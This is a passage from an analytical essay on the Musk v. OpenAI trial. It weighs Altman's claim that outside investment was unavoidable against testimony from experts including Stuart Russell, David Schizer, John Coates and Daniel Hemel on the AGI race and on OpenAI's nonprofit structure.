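OpenAI's own results, independent of anything Google did, also made the race feel more urgent inside the laboratory. In April 2018 Zilis told Musk that the Dota program's sharp improvement had made people at OpenAI worry that AGI might come sooner than they had thought.

### The defense and its critics

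Altman's claim that there was no other way is strongest when applied to raising billions of dollars, because Musk, who was suing him, had written in 2018 that OpenAI needed billions a year. Musk had also tried to find donors himself. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk saying that he had "worked hard on gates", who "didn't even stop by office". If Musk could not interest Bill Gates in donating, Altman and Brockman had little reason to think they could do much better with people as rich.

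Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, takes a middle position. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Hürriyet Daily News, that big things can be built with nonprofit money alone, but that AI's uncertainty made it a risky investment in OpenAI's early years. That risk gives Altman's defense only limited support, because donors and governments often pay for research that is too uncertain for investors, and most of the investors OpenAI approached in 2018 were not eager either. His defense is convincing for the years in which OpenAI spent billions, but the decision made in 2018 and 2019 was to prepare early for that spending.

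Russell, a professor at Berkeley, testified for Musk and criticized the race itself. He said the economic value of AGI gave companies an enormous incentive to be first, a handful of winners might control most of the world's economic activity, and safety might become "a secondary consideration". Until someone solves the safety problem, he said, "each company feels that it needs to be in this race". This partly supports OpenAI's leaders, because it suggests they sincerely felt they had no choice. But if every company feels this way, each helps create the pressure it is responding to.

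OpenAI's side could reply that Musk faced the same incentives, and Russell agreed under cross-examination that he would if Tesla was developing AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that before the jury came in one morning, Judge Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that "despite these risks" their client was creating a company "in the exact same space". This reply weakens Musk's credibility but does not refute Russell's argument. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* objects more persuasively that a general tension between safety and the pursuit of AGI does not prove that OpenAI broke any particular promise.

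The expert witnesses argued mostly about whether OpenAI had treated its nonprofit properly. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly working out what it was getting in return. Microsoft's lawyer asked him whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI could not pursue for lack of money. Schizer answered that it could have had more. John Coates of Harvard Law School, testifying for OpenAI, said Schizer's opinions were repeatedly mistaken and sometimes unsupported by any calculation. They disagreed about the price of later deals, and a bad price in 2023 would not mean that OpenAI could have done without investors in 2019.

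Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who also testified for OpenAI, examined the 100 largest American charities and found that 92 percent had for-profit subsidiaries, Local News Matters reported. He said some subsidiaries are larger than the charity, and gave the example of the trust that owns the Hershey chocolate company and runs a school for poor children in Pennsylvania. A for-profit arm is therefore not a sign of bad faith. But the trust uses Hershey's profits to run the school, and the chocolate company does not do the teaching. OpenAI moved its researchers and nearly all its technology into its for-profit arm, so the people doing the charity's work now had a financial stake in how it turned out.
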